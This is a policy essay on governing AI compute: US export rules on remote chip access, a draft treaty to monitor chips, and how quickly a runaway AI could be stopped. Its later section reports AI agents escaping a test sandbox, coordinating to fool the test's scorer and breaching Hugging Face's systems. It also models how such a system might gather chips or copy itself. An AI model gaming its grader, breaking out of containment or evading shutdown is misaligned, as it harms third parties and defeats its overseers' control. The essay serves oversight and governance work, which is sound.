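American export regulations apply to an item for as long as it exists, whoever owns it. A server that Nvidia sold to a Malaysian company is still subject to the regulations when that company resells it, and a chip from a Taiwanese fab is still subject to them after another firm builds it into a server.

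BIS regulates computing services through the concept of an in-country transfer, which normally means that an item goes to a new user or a new use within the same foreign country. The rule treats a switch from a permitted to a restricted use as such a transfer, even if the chip does not move and its operator does not change. Companies that ship chips without a license must now also warn the recipient that a later switch to a restricted use would require one. An operator who has received this warning can hardly claim ignorance of the requirement, but chips sold before 19 November came without the warning.

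A company that challenged the rule in court could argue that BIS is really regulating a service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act bill, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress to regulate such a service. BIS could answer that it regulates the use of American hardware, and that the law has long let it restrict how the exports it allows are used.

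BIS's answer is fairly strong when an operator gives a Chinese customer chips that someone else used before. It is weaker when that customer has rented the chips since they arrived, because there has been no change that could be called a transfer. This may be why the rule threatens existing operators with the loss of future chips, since BIS can refuse a license for the next shipment without a new theory of cloud services.

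Enforcement abroad has practical limits as well. American officials can't enter a Malaysian data center without the host government's consent, and they can't easily collect a fine from an operator with no assets in the United States. They learn about an operator's customers mainly from what the operator tells its suppliers, and a customer can hide behind a front company. Once the operator stops buying, suppliers can no longer withhold shipments to make it answer.

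The rule also puts pressure on host governments. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it is considering consequences that include restrictions on their exports to the United States, new license requirements for chips and a lower status under US export controls. These measures could do serious harm to a country that wants to become a hub for data centers. But they would also hurt operators there who follow the rule, so Washington may be reluctant to punish a whole country over a single violator.

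### When an operator has reason to comply

For an operator outside American jurisdiction, compliance is largely a business decision. Let L be the profit it loses by dropping its restricted customers, F the profit it expects from US-controlled chips it has yet to receive, and p the probability that BIS finds out about a violation and cuts it off. Leaving fines aside, it pays to comply if:

p × F > L

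L is usually much less than what the restricted customer pays, because the operator can rent the same chips to someone else. As an invented example, suppose a Chinese customer brings in a profit of $50 million a year, another customer would bring in $40 million, and the chips will be useful for three more years. L is then $30 million. If F is $200 million, compliance pays whenever p is above 15%. If the operator could find no other customer, L would be $150 million and p would have to exceed 75%. The shortage of 2026 helps BIS because operators with spare H100s can easily find new customers, and because places in the queue for new chips are worth more.

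The choice is easy for a large cloud company. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a company that stopped buying would lose 60% of its share in one year. Switching to AMD's or Google's chips wouldn't avoid American controls, because TSMC makes those too.

Other operators have much less to lose:

- An investor with one finished building may only want to run its chips until they wear out. F is close to zero.
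- Companies that BIS has already cut off can't be threatened with the same penalty again. Megaspeed, for example, still has the 86,000 processors that Nvidia found at its sites.
- Chinese-owned data centers abroad already need a license for every advanced chip they buy, so many of them expect few new ones.
- Operators who buy from smugglers lose little when legal suppliers turn them away.
- An operator could switch to Huawei, but Huawei's whole output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, and Chinese customers want most of it.

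An operator may also be able to escape the penalty by founding a new company. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary reportedly kept receiving Nvidia chips for eight months after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list. If the owners can buy chips again under another name, they lose only the time and money spent setting up the new company, so the penalty does little to deter them, however likely BIS is to detect the violation.

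The threat also depends on American willingness to keep selling chips. A government that stopped all sales to a country, or halted chip production altogether, could no longer offer future chips as a reward for using the old ones as it wished, so F would be zero for everyone affected. The prospect of future supply can therefore govern installed chips, but it works best while the industry is growing and the old chips are becoming less important anyway. It would not work during a halt, when the installed chips would matter most.

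### Early responses from industry and host countries

Lawyers for the industry have focused on what compliance will require. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to renegotiate contracts to learn about their customers' customers, and to need a reliable way to measure TPP across all of them. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to restricted companies from the rest, and comment on the threshold before the January deadline. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the rule may also affect those who finance data centers. A lender who counted on rent from a Chinese tenant now depends on a license that BIS may refuse.

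There are signs of disagreement within the US government too. BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. WilmerHale reads it as evidence of a split over whether to issue the rule at all. Such a split would matter to operators weighing the risk, because BIS must process their applications and punish violations.

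Two weeks after the rule appeared, Nvidia announced a plan to require location software at foreign neoclouds. That software shows only where a chip is, but a seller must now also ask who the operator's customers are, and only the operator can answer that.

Malaysia's government has said that data centers must comply with the American rules, according to CNA, and the trade minister has stressed that not all data centers are affected. But the government still has no record of the operators' Chinese customers that would show which ones are affected. The 90-day period for existing operators ends on 17 February.

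## A draft treaty that would gather existing chips into monitored data centers

The American rule on remote access does little to constrain an operator who needs no more chips. A treaty could cover such operators, because each host government would enforce it within its own borders. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Barnett, have drafted one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress toward artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The researchers fear that such a system would cause human extinction, and they think the halt might have to last for decades. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't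 exist yet.

Scher and colleagues judge the danger by the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total, so their draft treaty starts with existing chips.

### Sixteen chips and three training limits

Under the draft, any group of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory (1,280 gigabytes) than 16 H100s must be in a data center that its government has declared and opened to inspectors. Chips form a group if they are in the same place, if links faster than 25 gigabits per second join their machines, or if they work together over a network. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed the limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

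Large data centers could stay where they are, and owners would keep their chips. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a bigger site and use it over the network, as cloud customers already do. Governments would have 120 days to find, list and gather all the chips the rule covers. They would update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would stay on the list until inspectors certified its destruction, so a smuggler couldn't pass off missing chips as broken ones.

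The draft also limits training. In a year, 16 H100s at 40% utilization can perform:

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31,500,000 ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization, which makes the same chips 2.5 times as fast. The table gives both timings:

| Training run | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s at 40% | Time on the authors' assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | 18 days | 7 days |
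| Over 10^23 FLOP, on a model that existed before the treaty | Banned | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| Over 10^24 FLOP, on a new model | Banned | 5 years | 2 years |

The largest cluster that could legally escape monitoring would therefore need years to break the ban on new models, but it could break the ban on retraining old ones within months. Developers have published the weights of many powerful models, so the owner of a small cluster could easily get one to retrain. The limit on clusters fits the ban on retraining less well than it fits the other limits on training.

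The draft's ban on new models starts at a tenth of the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk, or a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in 2025, took three times as much compute as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict how much training would make a model dangerous, and because better methods get more capability out of the same compute.

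Training runs that use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who could examine the code and the data. Developers could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body that administers the treaty could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

### Tracking new chips and inspecting suspicious sites

The treaty would use the chokepoints to count chips. Monitoring would begin at the factories that make the processors and high-bandwidth memory, and would follow each chip until a declared data center installed it. Any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Other factories could continue, perhaps under an annual cap. Their production would avoid the drawback of a complete halt, which would leave old chips as the entire supply.

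The draft treaty would reverse part of American policy by presuming approval for chip sales between members, so China could again buy Nvidia's best products. Chipmaking equipment would be harder to buy, because each sale would need the consent of both the United States and China. In exchange, SMIC and CXMT would come under international monitoring, which export controls cannot achieve. Taiwan could accept inspections without being a party, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

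A member that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile search vehicles leaving the site. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

The weak point is that a challenge inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other could still use its own intelligence services, as both countries are expected to do under the draft. A refusal would look suspicious, but that suspicion would be much less useful than an inspection.

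### How officials would find existing chips

The search would start with the largest clusters, because they can break the training limits fastest. Under the paper's assumptions, 10,000 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, 1,000 in 12 days and 100 in about four months. Authorities would place clusters of more than 10,000 under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Most clusters would come under monitoring at about the time they could finish a banned run. Bringing the smallest clusters under monitoring would take up to two years, which conflicts with the 120-day deadline in the treaty text.

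Officials would combine several methods:

1. **Reports from owners.** The law would require everyone with a covered cluster to declare it. This is quick and cheap, but it misses anyone who lies.
2. **Sales records.** Authorities would compare the declarations with several years of records from chip designers and server makers. Even secret government projects probably bought their chips through companies that kept records. The method misses smuggled chips, and it loses track of chips that buyers resold without paperwork. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have taken 100,000 to 1 million H100s to China, a range that includes Epoch AI's later estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents.
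3. **Satellites and power use.** A site with more than 10,000 H100s usually has a substation, gives off a lot of heat and covers a large area. Inspectors could also visit aluminum smelters and other plants that use enough electricity to disguise a data center. Neither method is much use for small clusters. A hundred H100s draw about 125 kilowatts before cooling, which would not stand out in a factory.
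4. **Interviews and undercover work.** Data centers need technicians, cooling engineers and suppliers, any of whom may mention an undeclared site. Police could pose as chip traders to catch private smugglers. A military project with carefully chosen staff would be harder to uncover, and police can't run such operations in a rival country.
5. **Whistleblowers.** The draft offers them anonymity, protection from retaliation and asylum for their families. A whistleblower can reveal a cluster of any size, but nobody can count on one coming forward.
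6. **Inspections.** A visitor can tell at once whether a building is a data center. But inspectors need a reason to choose that building, and permission to enter.

Governments could also buy chips from small owners, including broken chips that someone might repair. Software that reports a chip's location would help track chips held by private owners, but owners of old chips could refuse to install the update it requires.

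Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find. Most computing power is in large data centers, so the search would account for most of it within days. But if the search missed even 1% of the stock at the end of 2025, that would be enough for two clusters of 100,000 chips.

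### From switching chips off to checking their work

Once inspectors have located the chips, the simplest way to prevent training is to keep them switched off. Inspectors can confirm today that chips are off with regular visits, cameras and power meters. The draft makes shutdown the fallback whenever other checks aren't good enough. But keeping chips off destroys their economic value, and Scher and colleagues want people to keep using existing AI models.

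A less drastic method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside. A group producing 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, at about 4 bytes each, would send 3.2 megabits per second, so a 10-megabit-per-second link is enough to serve users. Sending one 2-terabyte correction to a trillion-parameter model over the same link would take 18 days, making ordinary training across groups impractically slow.

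This works better against large training runs than against the smaller ones the draft would ban. One group of 128 H100s at 40% utilization can reach 10^24 FLOP on its own in about seven and a half months. Inspectors would need to make the groups smaller or also check what each group does.

That check could be a form of accounting. The owner declares every job, and inspectors verify enough of the declarations to show that the unexplained chip time is too short for a banned run:

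1. The data center logs its jobs and regularly saves the state of any model in training.
2. Inspectors choose parts of the logs at random.
3. They repeat those computations on machines that both sides trust and compare the results.
4. They add up the computing time that they can't account for.

The low training limit makes inspection very demanding. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. A banned run of 10^24 FLOP is 0.08% of that and would take the whole cluster seven hours. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9% of the year's computing. For a cluster of 1,000 H100s, 92% would be enough. It would also be hard to build a computer center that both American and Chinese officials trust with their secrets.

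Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated how close such techniques are to practical use. "Near-term" means that a technique needs engineering but no fundamental research, and "requires research" means that it seems possible but has no working prototype:

| Technique | What it can show or do | Readiness according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | Whether chips are present | Usable now |
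| Power monitoring | Whether a large computing load is running | Usable now for rough detection, near-term for recognizing AI work |
| Software that classifies jobs | Whether chips are training a model | Usable now with honest owners, near-term with dishonest ones |
| Limits on network links | Keeps groups of chips from training together | Near-term with outside equipment, speculative inside the chip |
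| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether the owner described the run truthfully | Requires research |
| Counters inside the chip | How many operations it has performed | Requires research |
| Off-switches inside the chip | Stops the chip if its permission expires | Requires research |

The methods that are ready now mostly show where chips are and roughly how busy they are. The methods that could verify a training limit without people constantly present are the least mature. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia built them to help programmers find faults, and an owner could probably manipulate them.

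New chips with secure counters may take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become common, according to an estimate Ansari cites. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about a secure processor that technicians could add beside existing chips. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. Installing the processors would be much easier if the chips had already been gathered into a limited number of buildings.

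### Military sites and secret stockpiles

Governments are least willing to admit foreign inspectors to military data centers. The draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at these sites. This makes the treaty easier to sign, but it also makes cheating easier in the places where a secret project would be easiest to hide.

Arms control offers a partial precedent. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of each other's former missile plants. They could weigh departing vehicles and x-ray some of them without entering the plant. This worked because missiles are large. But a model trained in secret can leave on a disk or through a cable, so inspectors outside would have to rely on the data center's power use, heat and network traffic.

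Barnett suggests using satellite images, power data and purchase records in place of full access. These would probably reveal a military site with 10,000 chips, but give much less assurance about one with 1,000. Scher and colleagues accept that secret state projects could still make the treaty fail.

A government could also buy chips before signing and hide them. Buyers have stocked up before much milder controls took effect. Samsung, for example, shipped 7 million stacks of memory to China in the month before the American deadline. At the 2025 price, 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million, which many governments could afford. At 40% utilization, those chips could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in three days.

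The draft answers that intelligence services should start tracking chips before the treaty takes effect and that old sales records would expose large purchases. This is persuasive for purchases a government makes in its own name, but less so for purchases through front companies. Chips in a warehouse use no electricity, so satellites and power meters might not detect them until the training run had begun, and three days is very little time to respond. Although a stockpile of this size could be used to break the treaty quickly, it would not come close to the frontier, since repeating Grok 4's training would take about four years.

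### Training spread over many small sites

A cheater could keep every site below 16 H100s and connect them over the internet. At 40% utilization, five such sites would reach 10^24 FLOP in a year, and a hundred would reach it in 18 days. Repeating Grok 4's training in a year would take about 2,500 sites. The draft forbids owners from linking small clusters this way, but inspectors wouldn't routinely visit clusters that small.

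Slow links between sites are less of an obstacle if each site trains alone for a while before sharing its results. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. One project exchanged updates only every 38 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, an update for a 10-billion-parameter model is 20 gigabytes, which takes less than three minutes to send at 1 gigabit per second, so the chips would wait only about 7% of the time. Barnett cites a 2026 project that trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet.

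It is still unclear whether these methods can keep up with frontier training. The draft's memory limit is meant to constrain them. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a site with 1,280 gigabytes could train a model of roughly 80 billion parameters. A much larger model would have to be split among the sites, which would then have to exchange data far more often.

Barnett suggests that governments could also lower the permitted cluster size, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or assign intelligence agencies to find the sites. Lowering the limit would bring many more harmless owners under inspection, and a skilled cheater could disguise the traffic. The best protection may be the number of people involved. Running 2,500 secret sites takes many more helpers than running five, and any of them could talk.

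### When less computing is enough

Better training methods would weaken every limit in the draft, even without cheating. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r every year, with r between 3 and 60 in the estimates that Barnett cites, a 100-fold cut takes:

years = ln(100) / ln(r)

| Yearly reduction | Time until a 100-fold cut |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years |
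| 60-fold | 1.1 years |

After a 100-fold cut in training compute, a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP, the most the draft allows, would take 10^22, the draft's lowest limit. Sixteen H100s could train it in 18 days, and the owner wouldn't have to tell anyone. A model as capable as Grok 4 would fit under the highest limit after a 500-fold cut, which would take 5.7 years at the slow rate and 1.5 years at the fast one.

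The 60-fold figure comes from Scher, who presents it as a possible rate at which later models catch up with earlier ones. At that rate, officials would have to lower the permitted cluster from 16 H100s to one within eight months to keep the same level of protection. At the 3-fold rate, they would have two and a half years. Once the limit reached one H100, further reductions would require monitoring ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if it were possible.

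They therefore want the treaty to ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Officials would interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 research staff, and think only a few hundred people are critical to frontier progress. But a few researchers with common hardware could work unnoticed on an entirely different approach to AI. Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer design behind today's language models cut the compute needed sevenfold on its own.

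The research ban is essential to the treaty, because counting chips is of little use if the number needed to build dangerous AI keeps falling. It is also the part of the treaty that control of ASML, TSMC or the memory makers could do least to enforce.

### What a halt would cost

The treaty would have large drawbacks even if it worked perfectly. Scher and colleagues concede that it would sacrifice useful AI capabilities, end the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. At $500,000 for 16 H100s, the computing power installed by the end of 2025 would have cost about $600 billion, though the real figure is probably lower because newer chips offer more computing power per dollar. Owners could still run existing models on their chips, but companies also bought those chips to train better models, which the treaty would stop.

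Whether the treaty's benefits justify its burdens depends on a risk that nobody can measure. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% could reasonably reject the treaty and prefer less burdensome measures.

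Critics also doubt that training compute is the right thing to limit. Ansari summarizes Sara Hooker's argument that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. For example, a model can solve harder problems without further training if it uses more computing power for each answer. Ansari also cites Milton Mueller, who makes the broader argument that AI uses ordinary distributed computing, so controlling it would require controlling nearly all computing.

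Mueller's objection is too strong for today's frontier training, which still happens in a small number of very large data centers. It becomes more convincing as training spreads to smaller sites and needs fewer chips.

Enforcement is also doubtful. The draft's measures escalate from diplomacy and sanctions to cyberattacks, seizures and military strikes on data centers. Such threats might deter a small country, but they are much less believable between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons and whose compliance matters most. The draft's main model, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues believe that even one country building superintelligence would be a catastrophe, so their treaty would need to prevent violations more reliably than the Non-Proliferation Treaty has.

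Governments could also abuse registers of chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that the current race is more dangerous, since it could leave a handful of people in control of superintelligence. That answer depends on their view that superintelligence may come soon.

These objections apply more strongly to signing the whole treaty now than to its early stages, in which governments would map where chips are, share some of that information and develop ways to check how data centers use the chips. Those steps would cost comparatively little, and some would also help enforce existing export controls.

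### A model is easier to run than to train

Governments could take those early steps and postpone the halt until the danger is clearer. Barnett's strongest argument against waiting is that a finished model can run on a tiny fraction of the chips that trained it. Governments can monitor the places where such a model could be trained, but monitoring everywhere it could run would be far harder.

The weights of the largest open models take up about 1 terabyte and would fit in the memory of 16 H100s, so a cluster small enough to escape the draft's monitoring could run one. Inspectors would have 200 clusters to watch if all 20 million H100-equivalents were in clusters of 100,000, but 1.25 million if they were in clusters of 16.

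Deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem, because developers save many copies during training and sending 1 terabyte over a 1-gigabit connection takes a little over two hours. No known method can prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Inspectors would therefore have to look for forbidden uses on a huge number of machines, or ensure they run only approved models.

A small cluster can run only a few copies of a model, and large clusters would already be monitored. This limits the harm if the danger comes from using a model on a massive scale, but it helps little if one copy is enough, for instance to help someone design a biological weapon.

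A model that could do AI research could find better training methods just by running, even under a ban on human research. Each improvement would reduce the number of chips needed to train the next dangerous model. The draft lets existing models run on the assumption that they can't yet contribute much to such research. Scher and colleagues made that judgment in August 2025, and Barnett writes in 2026 that AI companies are racing to automate AI research. If the assumption no longer holds, limiting training would not be enough, and the treaty would also have to control how people use existing models.

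## An AI system running outside its developer's control

The draft treaty limits what people may do with AI models and assumes that people control those models. In July 2026, OpenAI briefly lost control of some AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as a command line. The agents broke out of one of the company's tests and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attack gives some idea of how much time people would have to stop a system that went further and tried to collect computing power for itself.

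### From the break-in to the shutdown

The test measured how well models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. It ran each agent in an isolated virtual computer, which should have kept the agent from reaching the other agents and the open internet. Some of the tasks were impossible.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) finds that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised board and about 700 joined the attack. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long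 transcripts, and warn that those tools are often unreliable.

OpenAI gives these dates in its technical report:

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents get access to the internet |
| 11 to 13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
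| 21 | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 23 | OpenAI staff report that every workload using this family of models has stopped |
| 29 | OpenAI finds one more version still running and shuts it down |

The agents took less than 13 hours to get from a single Hugging Face server to administrator access on several clusters. OpenAI worked out that its models were responsible nine days after the attack began. By then, Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its systems and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The two companies made the connection when they compared evidence and found the same stolen credentials.

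OpenAI could have acted sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw agents messaging each other and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the same test, but the staff on call said there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed warnings. The nine days therefore reflect how well prepared OpenAI was, and a better-prepared developer could be much faster.

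The incident did not show AI agents spreading to new hardware or improving themselves. The agents ran commands on other companies' servers, but OpenAI's reconstruction of the attack does not include any copying of the model to those servers. The model appears to have stayed on machines that OpenAI could switch off. OpenAI still needed nine days after 20 July to find the last running version, and the search would have been harder if copies had been running in other companies' data centers.

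### What a halt in chip production could do in that time

An advanced chip typically spends about four months in the fab and another month or so in packaging and testing, though these are rules of thumb and the time varies by product. Epoch AI assumes another three months between a chip's sale and its first use, which makes about eight months from the start of wafer processing to operation in a data center. That is more than 25 times as long as OpenAI took to trace the attack to its own models. Even a total of four months would be 13 times as long.

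The long production time also delays the effect of a halt. If fabs stop starting new wafers today, the chips already in production will keep arriving for eight months. With the stock growing 2.5-fold a year, the computing power in operation would by then have grown by a factor of:

2.5^(8/12) ≈ 1.84

Governments could act faster by also stopping every unfinished chip, server and shipment, but they would have to do so in many more places than a few fabs. The table compares the two kinds of halt, setting the computing power in operation today at 100 and ignoring breakdowns:

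| Time since the halt | No halt | Fabs start no new wafers | No new chips go into service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 102 | 102 | 100 |
| 1 year | 250 | 184 | 100 |
| 3 years | 1,560 | 184 | 100 |

Neither closing the fabs nor stopping every chip delivery would take any chips away from a runaway system within a week. In that time, closing the fabs would make no difference, and stopping deliveries would prevent only 2% of growth. After a year, a halt at the fabs would leave about a quarter less computing power in operation than there would otherwise have been. After three years it would leave almost 90% less, which could matter a great deal if the system were still outside its developer's control.

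A ban on building new fabs would take even longer to have an effect, because existing fabs will make most of the chips sold next year.

A halt over a false alarm would also be expensive. CNAS reports that TSMC has run its 3-nanometer chip lines at or above planned capacity since late 2025, partly by delaying maintenance. TSMC therefore could not quickly make up weeks of lost production. This would make governments reluctant to order a halt on early evidence, which is often all they would have in the first days.

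### The case for upstream control

Chip supply could still limit a system that needs time to become dangerous. If such a system improves mainly by training larger successors, it needs more and more chips, and a halt in chip production would stop the world's total from growing.

Suppose the system controls 10,000 H100s and each new generation takes ten times as much computing as the last, about the usual increase between generations of frontier models. To train each successor in the same time, it would need 100,000 H100s, then 1 million, then 10 million. Those 10 million would equal half of all the computing power that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025. The next generation would need 100 million, five times that total. If production had stopped, the system could not get that many anywhere, whereas the world would have them in less than two years if the stock kept growing at its present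 pace.

The system would probably run into trouble well before the third step. It would have to take chips that their owners were using, and the owners would notice. The 2026 shortage makes unnoticed use harder, because a data center with paying customers waiting has few idle chips. Repeating Grok 4's training run on 100,000 H100s would also take 145 days, during which investigators could look for a cluster drawing about 125 megawatts before cooling.

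Fewer chips also give an AI system outside its developer's control fewer places to run undetected. A copy of a large model needs about 16 H100s, so the stock of chips at the end of 2025 could run at most 1.25 million copies. Three more years of growth would raise that limit to more than 19 million.

This argument's weak point is its assumption that the system has to get bigger. If the system could improve its own training methods, it might need no new chips for some time. At the rates of progress that Barnett cites, better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability tenfold in seven months to two years. A system that did AI research well might make such gains faster, though it would need some of its chips for experiments. Halting chip production would not slow these improvements on chips the system already had.

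### How much a system could do with rented or stolen chips

A system that is already dangerous doesn't need to improve. The July attack gives a sense of how little hardware would be enough to cause serious trouble. Suppose that 128 H100s can produce 100,000 tokens per second for a large model, and that all 1,200 agents write 50 tokens per second at the same time. They would need:

1,200 × 50 / 100,000 × 128 ≈ 77 H100s

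OpenAI hasn't published the size of its model, so the real number could be several times higher. But even 770 H100s would be only 0.004% of the stock at the end of 2025. This number of chips is close to the 750 that a Chinese company can rent abroad before the American remote-access rule requires a license. The rule sets no such limit for most other customers. A system with money and a convincing front company might be able to rent that many without breaking into anything.

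In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills an AI system would need to replicate itself without human help. The tests cover getting money and computing power, copying the model's weights out of the developer's systems, installing them on new machines and staying there. The best of the five models in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had better than even odds of succeeding within ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but in only nine groups on the hardest versions.

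The institute concluded that none of the five models posed a credible threat of self-replication. The models had particular trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running. RepliBench also tests the steps separately, whereas a real system would have to complete all of them in a row without anyone stopping it. But those models were more than a year older than the ones that attacked Hugging Face, so the results may understate what current models can do.

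Identity checks support the case for downstream oversight. A cloud company that confirms who its customers are makes it harder for an AI system outside its developer's control to get access to chips. The company can start these checks within months and apply them to chips that are already installed.

Barnett points out that some AI systems might copy themselves widely but be far from able to cause large-scale harm. But Barnett regards the release of a system that could do both as almost impossible to reverse.

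### Who could act within days

**The developer** is usually in the best position to act first if the model is still on the developer's machines. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down workloads and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created within hours. To do this reliably, a developer needs a current list of every place where the model runs or is stored, monitoring that can tell a strange test result from an escape, and someone on duty with the authority to stop a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves", since a 13-hour attack can be over before someone reads the alert the next morning.

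**Cloud companies** matter most once a copy has left the developer. They can end a customer's workload in minutes, and they already know how many chips each customer rents. They would need contracts that allow immediate suspension, a contact available at all hours, and a way to check that a shutdown request is genuine, because a forged one would be an effective attack. Five American companies hold 71% of the world's AI computing power, so contacting a few companies could start a search of most of it, although a system trying to hide would have good reason to prefer the other 29%.

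**Power and network companies** can help if a data center's owner won't or can't act. Cutting the power stops the chips once the batteries and generators run out. Cutting the network leaves the system running but keeps it from copying itself or attacking anyone else. Both measures disrupt service for every other customer at the site, so the companies would want a legal order and protection from lawsuits. They would also need to know which site to disconnect. Sixteen H100s draw about 20 kilowatts, which is too little to stand out in an office building.

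**Governments** can compel the others to act, if they have the legal power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give the US government that power over large AI providers. Its main terms are:

- It covers companies that earned at least $500 million in a year from an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power.
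- These companies would have to be able to stop their models and cut off users.
- After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime.
- Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

The bill may not have helped in July, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and the attack on Hugging Face began in a test. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents left the test environment, but the bill's text is unclear on this. The bill also sets no separate duty for a data-center operator that only hosts the chips, so it would be weakest against a stolen copy running at a company that doesn't know it is there. Congress had not passed the bill by 6 August, when Lieu called for it to be passed in 2026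 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

Officials would also benefit from practice. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior American officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

### When the chips are in another country

Finding the culprit took four days from Hugging Face's disclosure, even though OpenAI and Hugging Face were willing to share evidence. If a company or government asked a foreign operator to cut off a paying customer, the operator might be unable to check the evidence and may have no duty even to reply.

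If the operator refused, the United States could threaten to withhold future chips, but the cutoff would take effect only at the next delivery, which could be months away. American agencies have also been slow to carry out such threats. The Commerce Department restricted Megaspeed 17 months after its agents inspected the company's premises.

The host government could order a shutdown much faster if its law allows this and its officials know where the chips are. Malaysia, for example, is still planning a law that would let its officials find out which operators have imported them. Governments could prepare by naming contacts who are available at all hours and agreeing on what evidence a request must include. They could also give a regulator the power to suspend a workload for a day or two while it checks the claim. A short suspension is easier to accept than a permanent one because a mistake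 would do the operator little harm.

A rival state is a harder case. Its officials might want to keep the system and study it. They might also suspect that the request was a trick to disable their computers, and the United States might be unwilling to reveal how it had found the system. The draft treaty would require a host to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but China and the United States could each veto an inspection on their own territory.

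Even 24 hours could be too long for a system that was able to copy itself. Sending 1 terabyte of weights over a 1-gigabit connection takes 8,000 seconds, so there is time for ten transfers in a row. If every copy made another one each time, the number of copies after a day would be:

2^10 = 1,024

These copies would need about 16,000 ready and unguarded H100s, and no known system has shown that it could find them. At that speed, though, a nine-day response would have a chance only if the system had trouble getting hardware. Identity checks and good security at data centers would make hardware harder to get.

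### Last resorts

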